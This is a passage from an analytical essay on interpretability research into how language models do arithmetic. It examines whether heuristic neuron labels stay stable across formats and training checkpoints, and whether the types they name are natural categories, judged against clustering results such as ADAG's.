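| Three-way Jaccard | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The exact match rates fit the neuron counts only as percentages of the labelled neurons, though the paper describes them as percentages of all shared neurons. For division, 105 of the 424 labelled neurons is 24.8%, but no whole number of the 768 shared neurons gives that figure. For addition, 53.9% therefore means about 320 of the 594 labelled neurons, or 41% of the 784 shared ones. The same correction applies to the claim that nearly all shared neurons get a label in every format. For addition, 96% of the labelled neurons do, which is 73% of the shared ones.

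Exact agreement is lower in the smaller models, averaging 23% in the 3B model and 17% in the 1B model. For division in the 1B model, it is 6%, or ten neurons.

Comparing families also hides changes within a family. If a neuron responded to sums ending in 7 when problems were written in symbols and to sums ending in 3 when they were written in code, it would be in the "result pattern" family both times and count as a perfect match. Agreement on the specific rule can only be lower than these figures.

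### How much agreement arises by chance

Some agreement is inevitable because a few families are very common. To estimate how much, Naganna and colleagues shuffled the family assignments among the neurons separately within each format, which kept each family as common as before. The last column below rescales the Jaccard similarity so that the shuffled value is 0 and perfect agreement is 1.

| Operation | Exact match, real | Exact match, shuffled | Jaccard, real | Jaccard, shuffled | Jaccard, rescaled |
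|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

For every operation, agreement is far higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones, so the labels clearly carry information about individual neurons that persists when the format changes. But the Jaccard similarity of 0.76 for multiplication is less impressive given that shuffled labels reach 0.57. The shuffled score is probably this high partly because broad rules such as "result is even" give many multiplication neurons the same families.

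The pairwise Jaccard values in this table come from the paper's significance test. They are lower than the values in its main results for addition (0.70 instead of 0.83) and division (0.49 instead of 0.67), but the same for multiplication, where every neuron has a label. The significance test therefore probably includes neurons that lack a label in one or more formats and counts a missing label as a disagreement.

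### Why the two measures can differ so much

Naganna and colleagues read these results as evidence that the neurons keep consistent roles, but on average more than two thirds of the labelled neurons change at least one family. Both can be true if most neurons keep some of their families and gain or lose others.

The threshold alone could produce this. A neuron might have one family that scores well above 0.6 and another that scores so close to 0.6 that it passes half the time, independently in each format. Its families would match in all three formats only if the borderline one passed every time or failed every time, which has a probability of 1/4. The expected Jaccard similarity would be 0.75 for pairs of formats and 0.63 for all three. A population of such neurons would almost reproduce the averages for Llama-3-8B, even if each neuron's behaviour changed only slightly.

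Neurons that mix a wave of period 100 with a much slower one are especially likely to undergo such changes. If the slow wave were a little stronger in word problems than in code, the neuron could gain a range label while its main pattern stayed the same.

But other explanations fit the averages equally well. A neuron might really respond to remainders in word problems and ignore them in code. The matching scores would show whether its response changed substantially, as in a drop from 0.85 to 0.30, or only trivially, as in a drop from 0.61 to 0.59. Researchers could also skip the labels and correlate the neuron's operand maps across formats.

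### Which families change

The counts by family give some indirect evidence. These are for addition in the largest and smallest models:

| Family | 8B, symbols | 8B, code | 8B, words | 1B, symbols | 1B, code | 1B, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result pattern | 808 | 800 | 758 | 124 | 160 | 87 |
| Result modulo | 596 | 606 | 558 | 166 | 183 | 175 |
| Result range | 387 | 389 | 411 | 92 | 151 | 71 |
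| Result value | 22 | 28 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Operand pattern | 222 | 226 | 292 | 147 | 160 | 228 |
| Operand range | 167 | 96 | 175 | 78 | 45 | 129 |
| Operand modulo | 17 | 11 | 19 | 32 | 22 | 36 |
| Operand value | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Both range | 63 | 61 | 61 | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| Both modulo | 22 | 34 | 40 | 18 | 16 | 19 |
| Identical operands | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Value" means one exact number, and "both" means that the rule concerns both operands. The paper presents these as counts of neurons by family, but they must be counts of labels, because there are 808 result patterns among only 784 neurons.

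In the 8B model, the totals are similar across formats, although this alone does not show that the same neurons have the same labels in each format. However, in all three models, operand-range labels are much rarer in code than in symbols, and operand-pattern labels are more common in word problems. If labels near the threshold only changed at random, the counts would not move in the same direction in every model. The formats probably do differ, but the difference may be small, because even a slight shift in many scores can move many neurons across the threshold.

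When sums are written with symbols, 56% of the 1B model's labels concern the result, compared with 76% in the 3B model and 79% in the 8B model. This is possibly because the 1B model finishes the sum late. Its answer becomes readable only in layer 14, and the probes do best in layer 15, the last one, so the same few layers may have to process the operands and produce the answer.

The 1B model's mix of neuron types also depends heavily on how the sum is written. For the same 332 neurons, 64% of the labels concern the result and 30% concern one of the operands in code, compared with 44% and 52% in word problems.

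### Sums in number words and questions about months

This comparison included only neurons that were on the list for all three formats, so their importance was already known to be stable. Models seem to share far fewer neurons between formats when the numbers are written as words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian number words. For each format, they used attribution patching to find the 1% of neurons that most affect a model's preference between, for example, its answers to 44 + 22 and 44 - 22.

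The average Jaccard similarity with the neurons for digits was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. The English value means that about a quarter of each set is shared. This is about 25 times the overlap expected by chance, but it seems too small to suggest a single circuit for every format.

The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Naganna and colleagues used only correct answers, while the models that de Varda and colleagues studied were often wrong with number words. Their median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English and 7% in Italian. Models with more overlap between digits and English were also more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75). On individual problems, a model almost always failed when it made little use of the neurons for digits, but it could still fail when it used them. Copied activations might repair failures where the model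 did use those neurons.

De Varda and colleagues did not label their neurons, and they point out that even when two formats use the same neurons, it may be unclear what those neurons compute.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* instead uses a neuron's period to describe what stays the same. The 28 addition neurons it studies in Llama-3.1-8B keep their periods and have similar activation patterns across questions about months, weekdays and hours. One neuron with period 10 responds in the same way to seven months after June as to seven hours after 06:00, and responds again to seventeen hours after 16:00. Goodfire published an interactive display for comparing the patterns.

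The way the neurons read their inputs does change, since the split between the gate and the other vector disappears in plain addition. A neuron's period may therefore be more stable than its heuristic type. However, the comparison is somewhat biased against the types, because the month questions only produce sums up to 36 and many range and digit rules could not apply to them.

### When the labels appear during training

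Only Nikankin and colleagues, in their original paper, have followed heuristic types through training. They used Pythia-6.9B because its developers published intermediate versions, or checkpoints. They analyzed checkpoints 10,000 training steps apart, from step 23,000, the earliest they considered good enough at arithmetic, to the final one at step 143,000.

They checked whether each neuron's final heuristic types were already present in that neuron at earlier checkpoints. Some were present at 23,000 steps, and the share rose gradually from there.

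They also measured each checkpoint's faithfulness twice, with all its heuristic neurons and with only those it shared with the final model. The shared neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. Labels that later disappeared therefore mostly belonged to neurons that contributed less.

To test whether the model used another method early in training, the researchers again switched off the neurons that fit a prompt. At every checkpoint, removing 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero on problems the model had solved, while removing random heuristic neurons did much less damage. The researchers conclude that the heuristics were the main mechanism throughout the period studied. The analysis starts after the first 16% of training, so it doesn't show whether the model used another method before then.

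Pythia is also weak at arithmetic. Even at the end of training, it gets only 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and 4% of subtractions right. It gets 75% of divisions right, but half of the division problems have the answer 0. The labels might settle differently in a model that is good at arithmetic.

The gradual rise is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because the researchers compared every checkpoint with the last one. If a random tenth of the neurons' labels changed every 10,000 steps throughout training, the checkpoint at 23,000 steps would share 28% of its labels with the final one, and the checkpoint at 133,000 steps would share 90%. The curve would rise smoothly even though the labels were not settling. A better test would be to compare pairs of checkpoints equally far apart and check whether the later pairs agree more.

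### Stable importance with a changing role

Studies of other tasks show that a neuron's importance and its role can change separately during training. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed the neurons that Pythia-1b uses to match a verb to its subject, as in "The key to the cabinet is". They found the smallest set of top-ranked neurons at the subject that accounted for at least half of the effect. At step 18,000 the set had 21 neurons, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end of training.

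But the model changed how it uses these neurons. Early in training, two attention heads carried the subject's number to the verb, and later a third head took over. Many of the same neurons switched from supplying the early heads to supplying the later one. The labelling procedure for arithmetic could miss such a change, because labels for operand rules depend only on when a neuron is active, not on which components use its output.

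Roles can also move from one component to another. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that one attention head in Pythia-160m stopped copying names partway through training, and that another took over continuing sequences such as "11, 12". The model's overall method for choosing the right name in a sentence stayed the same.

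In a model trained on computer code, even the set of neurons changed during training. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) tracked the 5% of neurons that respond most to each of 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for". For the elements whose grammar fixes the next token, the model's predictions of that token stopped improving within the first 4% of training, but the sets for all 169 elements kept changing until the end. Only 14% of the neurons in a set at that early point were still in it when training ended.

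This doesn't contradict the result for Pythia, because Wilam selected neurons by how strongly they respond, while Nikankin and colleagues selected them by their effect on the answer. But Wilam's method for identifying real changes would be useful for heuristic types. Wilam measured every set of neurons twice at the same checkpoint, using two collections of prompts with the same design. The two versions shared 84% of their neurons, so only changes beyond the remaining 16% count as real.

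Two sets of word problems with different wording could serve the same purpose for arithmetic labels. If only half of the neurons kept all their families across the two sets, an exact match rate of 53.9% across symbols, code and words would be about the highest rate possible with labels that unreliable. If nearly all neurons did, much of the disagreement between formats would be real.

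## Natural categories or convenient bins

The heuristic types could be natural categories, like chemical elements, or convenient bins, like clothing sizes. Every gold atom has 79 protons and every platinum atom has 78, so chemists working independently would draw the same line between the two metals. Body size varies continuously, so although the labels small, medium and large help customers, two shops can draw the lines in different places without either being wrong.

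If the types are natural categories, each important neuron does one or more of a limited number of jobs, such as detecting a range or a last digit. A researcher who had never seen Nikankin and colleagues' list of rules would then sort the neurons into roughly the same groups. If the types are convenient bins, neurons vary smoothly in what they respond to, and the list sets the boundaries between types.

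On both views, the neurons affect the answer and their operand maps contain real patterns. The views differ on cases such as the last-layer neuron that promotes 250 to 259, which has two range labels and a tens-digit label. The neuron may have several functions, or it may have one smooth response that each label describes only in part.

### Natural kinds

Philosophers of science call a grouping a "natural kind" if it reflects the structure of the world and not just the interests of the people who made it. Chemical elements are the standard example, because all atoms of an element share one defining property. Types of neurons are unlikely to meet so strict a test. Even two neurons that clearly detect sums ending in 7 will differ in strength and in their weaker responses to other sums.

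The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account that suits biology better. For Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that some underlying mechanism tends to keep together. Robins share a size, a song and a diet because they have common ancestors and breed with each other. No single property is essential, so a robin that cannot sing is still a robin. Because the properties go together for a reason, a biologist who has studied some robins can predict a good deal about others.

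For a heuristic type to be a good candidate for a natural category, its neurons should share more than the pattern used to classify them, and something should explain why they do. For example, neurons that respond to sums ending in 7 might also promote tokens ending in 7, sit in late layers and read the same periodic signal from the residual stream.

Pluralists such as John Dupré argue that there can be several legitimate ways to sort the same things. Evolutionary biologists group animals by ancestry and ecologists group them by diet, and both groupings support good predictions. Sorting animals by the first letter of their English names predicts almost nothing about them, so pluralism doesn't make that grouping legitimate. On this view, heuristic types, wave periods and digit positions could all be reasonable ways to group neurons if each supports predictions that the others don't.

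### Five tests

These ideas suggest five tests, on which the two views make different predictions.

| Test | If types are natural categories | If types are convenient bins |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Few neurons lie between two types | Neurons spread smoothly from one type to the next |
| Properties that go together | A neuron's input pattern helps to predict its output effect and its layer | Members share little beyond the pattern that defines the type |
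| Independent methods | Different methods put the same neurons together | The groups change with the method |
| New prompts | Types found on some prompts hold on others | Clear cases hold, but borderline ones shift |
| Settings | Most types survive a reasonable change of threshold or parameters | Small changes move many neurons |

The tests for gaps and for settings are closely related, because if a rule's matching scores were all either below 0.2 or above 0.9, every threshold in between would give the same labels.

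Success on new prompts is weaker evidence that a type has natural boundaries, because convenient bins can pass that test too. A clothing size, for example, predicts which shirts will fit a customer in a shop they have never visited. Similarly, a wave with period 10 repeats so regularly that any label fitted to part of its operand map will also fit the rest. Failing the test would still count against a type.

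Researchers should also run the tests on rival groupings, such as grouping neurons by period. If there were clear gaps between the neurons' periods but none between their heuristic types, the neurons would fall into natural categories, but not the ones Nikankin and colleagues list.

### Clustering neurons without a list of rules

The most direct way to look for natural groups is to let an algorithm form them. *ADAG*, short for "automatically describing attribution graphs" (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), presents such a method. Attribution graphs map the units that contributed to an answer and the links between them. The four researchers had earlier searched Llama for neurons that separate sums by last digit. Instead of starting from a list of properties, ADAG groups neurons by what drives them and what they promote.

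#### Attribution profiles

For every neuron that contributes enough to an answer, the method computes two lists of numbers, which together form its attribution profile:

$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = f \cdot \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial f}$$

Here $f$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th input token, and $z_j$ is the logit of the $j$-th candidate answer. The first list estimates how much of the activation comes from each input token. The second estimates how much the neuron adds to each of the model's five highest logits.

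To compare two neurons on one prompt, the researchers compute the cosine similarity of their input lists, $p$, and of their output lists, $q$. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists with the same proportions, 0 for unrelated ones and -1 for opposite ones. They replace negative values with zero and combine the two numbers with the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.3$, this gives 0.45, while the ordinary average would be 0.6. Two neurons with the same inputs but opposite effects get a similarity of zero. The method averages $S$ over all prompts on which both neurons contribute enough to count, and sets the average to zero if there are no such prompts.

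#### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering treats the neurons as points in a network and their similarities as links of different strengths, and tries to cut the network where the links are weak. It starts from the matrix

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

in which $S$ now holds the similarities of all pairs, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the total strength of each neuron's links. The $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give every neuron $k$ coordinates. A simpler algorithm, k-means, then divides the neurons into $k$ groups around $k$ centres.

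If the network consisted of $k$ unconnected parts, exactly $k$ eigenvalues would be zero, so a clear jump after the $k$-th eigenvalue is evidence of $k$ groups. Arora and colleagues instead chose the number of clusters by hand. The algorithm always returns the requested number of clusters, even when the neurons have no natural groups.

#### Silhouette scores

A silhouette score measures how well each item fits its cluster:

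$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is the item's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $b$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score approaches 1 for tight clusters that are far apart, is 0 for an item on the border between two clusters, and is negative for an item closer to another cluster than to its own.

Arora and colleagues report silhouettes for a different task, in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The table compares some of the methods they tried. Uneven size is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their average. Opposed pairs are pairs of neurons in the same cluster that push every candidate answer in opposite directions.

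| Method | Silhouette, 16 clusters | Silhouette, 64 clusters | Uneven size, 64 clusters | Opposed pairs, 64 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen method | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary average, negatives set to zero | -0.10 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| The same, with an unnormalised matrix | 0.09 | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| k-means on the raw profiles | -0.06 | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |

The researchers chose their clustering method over one with a higher silhouette score because its clusters are similar in size and almost never mix opposed neurons, which makes them easier to read and manipulate. Those are sensible aims for a tool, but natural groups can differ in size. If a model had 300 neurons for last digits and five for identical operands, a preference for balanced clusters could hide that difference.

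### What a low silhouette can mean

A score of 0.19 is low. If every neuron had this score, each neuron's average distance to its own cluster would be only 19% smaller than to the nearest other cluster. This seems to favour a smooth spread, but two constructed examples show why the score is not conclusive.

If points are spaced evenly along a line and the line is cut into many equal segments, the average silhouette is about 0.52. A score well above ADAG's can therefore come from bins that don't correspond to any gaps in the data.

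Now suppose several distinct groups have centres 10 units apart, and each point has 100 measurements, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. Assigning each point to the nearest centre would produce almost no mistakes. But the noise from 100 measurements adds up, so two points are on average 14.1 units apart within a group and 17.3 units apart across groups. The silhouette is therefore only 0.18, even though the groups hardly overlap.

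The low scores show that the neurons on the capitals task don't form tight clusters when measured by their attribution profiles. To learn whether there are gaps, a researcher could create artificial neurons that vary smoothly, run the same algorithm on them, and check whether the real neurons score higher.

Clusters with low silhouette scores can also affect the model's output. On the Dallas question, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues set one of the 64 clusters to zero, the top answer changed to "Texas", at 93.4%. The cluster's automatic description, "capital city first token", fits this result well.

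### The clusters for addition

Arora and colleagues also ran ADAG on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, this time with 256 clusters. They report no silhouette score for this task, but they examine one sum, 18 + 24, in detail. Its graph contains 57 clusters, which language models labeled.

Several labels resemble the preset types. "First operand 37-42" is a range, "first operand X4" is a digit pattern, and "correct even sums" is a remainder on division by 2. Arora and colleagues see this as confirming the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described. The result is significant because nobody gave the algorithm a list of ranges, digits or remainders.

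Other labels are too vague to identify a type. Four clusters are labeled "not[correct sums]", and two are labeled "correct diverse addition". The algorithm has 256 clusters for only 199 possible sums, so it can split neurons into very narrow groups, which may explain labels such as "sums equaling 123".

The cluster labelled "sums near 42" can be classified as a range, a digit pattern or a wave, depending on who describes it. Its label suggests a range, but its operand map is active for sums near 40 and again near 140. A wave with period 100 that peaked at 42 and 142 would score 0.75 on the rule "4 in the tens place" and 0.43 on "result between 30 and 60", so Nikankin and colleagues' procedure would classify it as a digit pattern.

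#### Switching the clusters off

Arora and colleagues set each cluster to zero in turn and recorded the model's probabilities for 18 + 24. After most of these changes, the right answer, 42, still had a probability of 91% to 94%, and the next most likely answer was 18, a copy of the first operand. The table shows four clusters.

| Label of the cluster set to zero | 42 | 18 | Other answers that gained |
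|---|---|---|---|
| Correct even operand sums | 81.2% | 14.1% | 41 (2.8%), 43 (1.5%) |
| Correct even sums | 74.2% | 16.6% | 40 (7.8%), 44 (0.6%) |
| First operand echo | 75.4% | 24.4% | None above 0.1% |
| Sums near 42 | 93.8% | 5.3% | 22 (0.3%), 44 (0.2%) |

Switching off the cluster in the first row makes the odd neighbours 41 and 43 more likely, as one would expect from a parity detector. Switching off the cluster for "correct even sums" mainly makes 40 more likely. Since 40 is also even, this cluster must help the model distinguish 42 from other even numbers. Its label describes a real feature of the cluster's map but not what the cluster contributes to this answer.

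The "first operand echo" cluster does nearly the opposite of what its label suggests. The model is more likely to repeat 18 without the cluster, and doubling the cluster's activations lowered the probability of 18 to 0.3%.

No cluster changed the top answer, whether the researchers set it to zero or doubled it. This fits the view that many small contributions support each sum. But the test covered only one sum, which the model answers with high confidence.

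#### Assumptions built into the method

ADAG has no preset types, but its definition of similarity still favours some groupings over others. For example, two neurons may both respond to the sum periodically, with period 10, but one peaks at sums ending in 2 and the other at sums ending in 7. Their similarity may be zero, either because they never both contribute enough on the same prompt or because, when they do, their effects on the candidate answers are opposed. The algorithm will therefore tend to put them in different clusters, whereas grouping neurons by period would put them together.

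The input lists are also less informative for sums than for questions about cities. On 18 + 24, they show how much of a neuron's activation comes from "18" and how much from "24", but not whether the size or the last digit of 18 mattered. A parity neuron and a range neuron can have the same input list, so the method has to distinguish them by their effects on the candidate answers and by the prompts on which they appear.

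#### Coherent groups can miss the mechanism

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simpler approach in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They had a language model write a short description of each feature, based on texts that activate it, and then group the descriptions. The features come from transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

This produced 1,885 groups on about 200 additions. About 65% had names that described only the text of the prompt, such as "plus sign", and another 29% had names that referred to the output of a number. Only 12 groups, less than 1%, had names that described a step in arithmetic.

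Yet the groups did well on a standard test of quality. Given a group's description and ten features, a language model picked out the one that belonged to the group 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything important about the computation. The same problem applies to heuristic types, since "responds to even first operands" may describe a neuron accurately and consistently without being a step in how the model adds.

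Their result is only weak evidence against natural types in Llama. The language model based its descriptions on general text, where a feature for numbers ending in 6 may look like one for years or prices. Operand maps would have given the model far better information.

### Applying the tests to arithmetic neurons

The best evidence of gaps between types comes from periods. The 28 addition neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild* form separate clusters by period, and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons also have a few common periods.

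The evidence on gaps is indirect for the preset types. Nikankin and colleagues chose the 0.6 threshold as a compromise between false labels and missed ones. If the scores had formed a low group and a high group with few in between, a threshold in the gap would have avoided most errors of both kinds. The need for a compromise suggests that many scores lie in the middle. A histogram of the scores for each rule would test this directly, but the paper does not include one.

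Whether the types are natural categories may also depend on the layer. The last-digit neurons that Arora and colleagues found in layers 19 and 20 each respond to two neighbouring digits, while those in later layers are more selective. Types could blend into one another in the layers that compute the sum and be more sharply separated in the layers that output it.

Some properties of neurons clearly occur together. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the division at layer 19 in GPT-J also holds for individual neurons. Neurons in earlier layers mostly respond to the operands and feed into later components, while neurons in later layers mostly respond to the sum and promote the answer.

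This supports Nikankin and colleagues' distinction between indirect and direct heuristics, which also links what a neuron responds to with what it does. It does not support the distinction between range, modulo and digit-pattern neurons, because all three types occur for both operands and results. For result rules, the matching score also guarantees some agreement between input and output. A better test would compare range and modulo neurons on properties the score does not use, such as their layer or the attention heads they depend on. Neither paper reports such a comparison.

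Independent methods agree on some types. Anthropic's features for Claude, the AUROC search and ADAG's clusters all include units for approximate size and for last digits, and the two studies of Llama also found parity. They provide much less support for remainders on division by numbers such as 7 or 9, at least for sums. Agreement on types doesn't show that the methods would group the same neurons together. None of these studies tested that, which would require applying two methods to one set of neurons and counting how often both put a pair in the same group.

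The types carry over only partly to new prompts. Naganna and colleagues found that neurons' labels agreed across symbols, code and word problems far more than shuffled labels would, but most labelled neurons gained or lost at least one heuristic family. None of these studies labelled neurons on half of the operand pairs and tested the labels on the other half.

The published evidence is thinnest on how the labels depend on settings such as the threshold. Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues both report labels only at a threshold of 0.6. The constructed neuron that mixes a fast and a slow wave in equal parts has two types at a threshold of 0.6, one at 0.68 and none at 0.7. It is not known how many real neurons are this sensitive to the threshold.

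Even the set of neurons to be sorted depends on how many the researcher keeps per layer. When Naganna and colleagues compared the top neurons for the three formats, the overlap peaked at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then declined. The usual cutoff of 200 therefore includes many neurons that matter mainly in one format. A researcher who kept only 50 might find more stable types.

### Three accounts of the types

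#### Real mechanisms

The case for treating the types as mechanisms rests on neurons that are hard to explain with the wave account, such as those for equal operands and for multiples of 13. A model trained on ordinary text might well have learned such facts separately. Switching off neurons chosen by their labels also damages the expected answers, though this is partly because of how researchers assign the labels.

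This account can still be right if some neurons have several labels. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) draw on interpretability research to argue that a model's output comes from many overlapping mechanisms. On their view, a single part of the model can serve several mechanisms, and different combinations may be enough for the same task. If they are right, it is unreasonable to demand that each neuron have exactly one type. But if a neuron may have any number of types, extra labels no longer count against the list of types, and the claim that the types are real becomes harder to test.

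Evidence of sharp boundaries would strengthen the account most. If a range neuron's effect dropped abruptly between 180 and 181 in several formats, its category would be hard to dismiss as a convenient bin.

#### The visible surface of waves or digit circuits

On this account, the patterns in the operand maps are real, but they are effects of simpler waves. A handful of waves can produce last-digit, parity and tens-digit labels, and mixtures with slower waves can produce ranges. In Boyd's terms, the wave would be the mechanism that holds a neuron's properties together, so the natural categories would be the waves' periods.

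Digit circuits offer a similar explanation, with separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that ordinary decimal digits are a kind of helix, with periods 10, 100 and so on. The two explanations differ mainly in their predictions at the boundaries between digits.

The main weakness of this account is that its evidence comes mostly from addition and subtraction. Even for addition, fitted waves do not fully reproduce what GPT-J's important neurons do, and Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves suggest that the Clock could be one method among several. Waves may therefore explain the patterns of many labelled neurons, but not all of them.

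#### Useful summaries

The most modest view is that the types are descriptions people find helpful. Nikankin and colleagues come close to this view when they concede that their types rest on "human-identifiable definitions". ADAG is a step towards the less biased method they hope for, but people still chose its similarity measure and number of clusters, and its names came from language models trained on human writing.

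Heuristic types can be a useful summary without having natural boundaries, as long as they serve a purpose. Queloz and Beckmann similarly argue that researchers should adapt the concept of "understanding" to the need it serves. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis, for example, needs a concept that separates reliable procedures from fragile shortcuts. One can judge heuristic types the same way, by what people can do with them.

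The heuristic types work well for finding neurons that matter for a given sum. They seem less suited to changing an answer in a controlled way, which worked best when Du and colleagues considered many neurons together. A shortage of neurons with matching labels also does not explain the model's mistakes.
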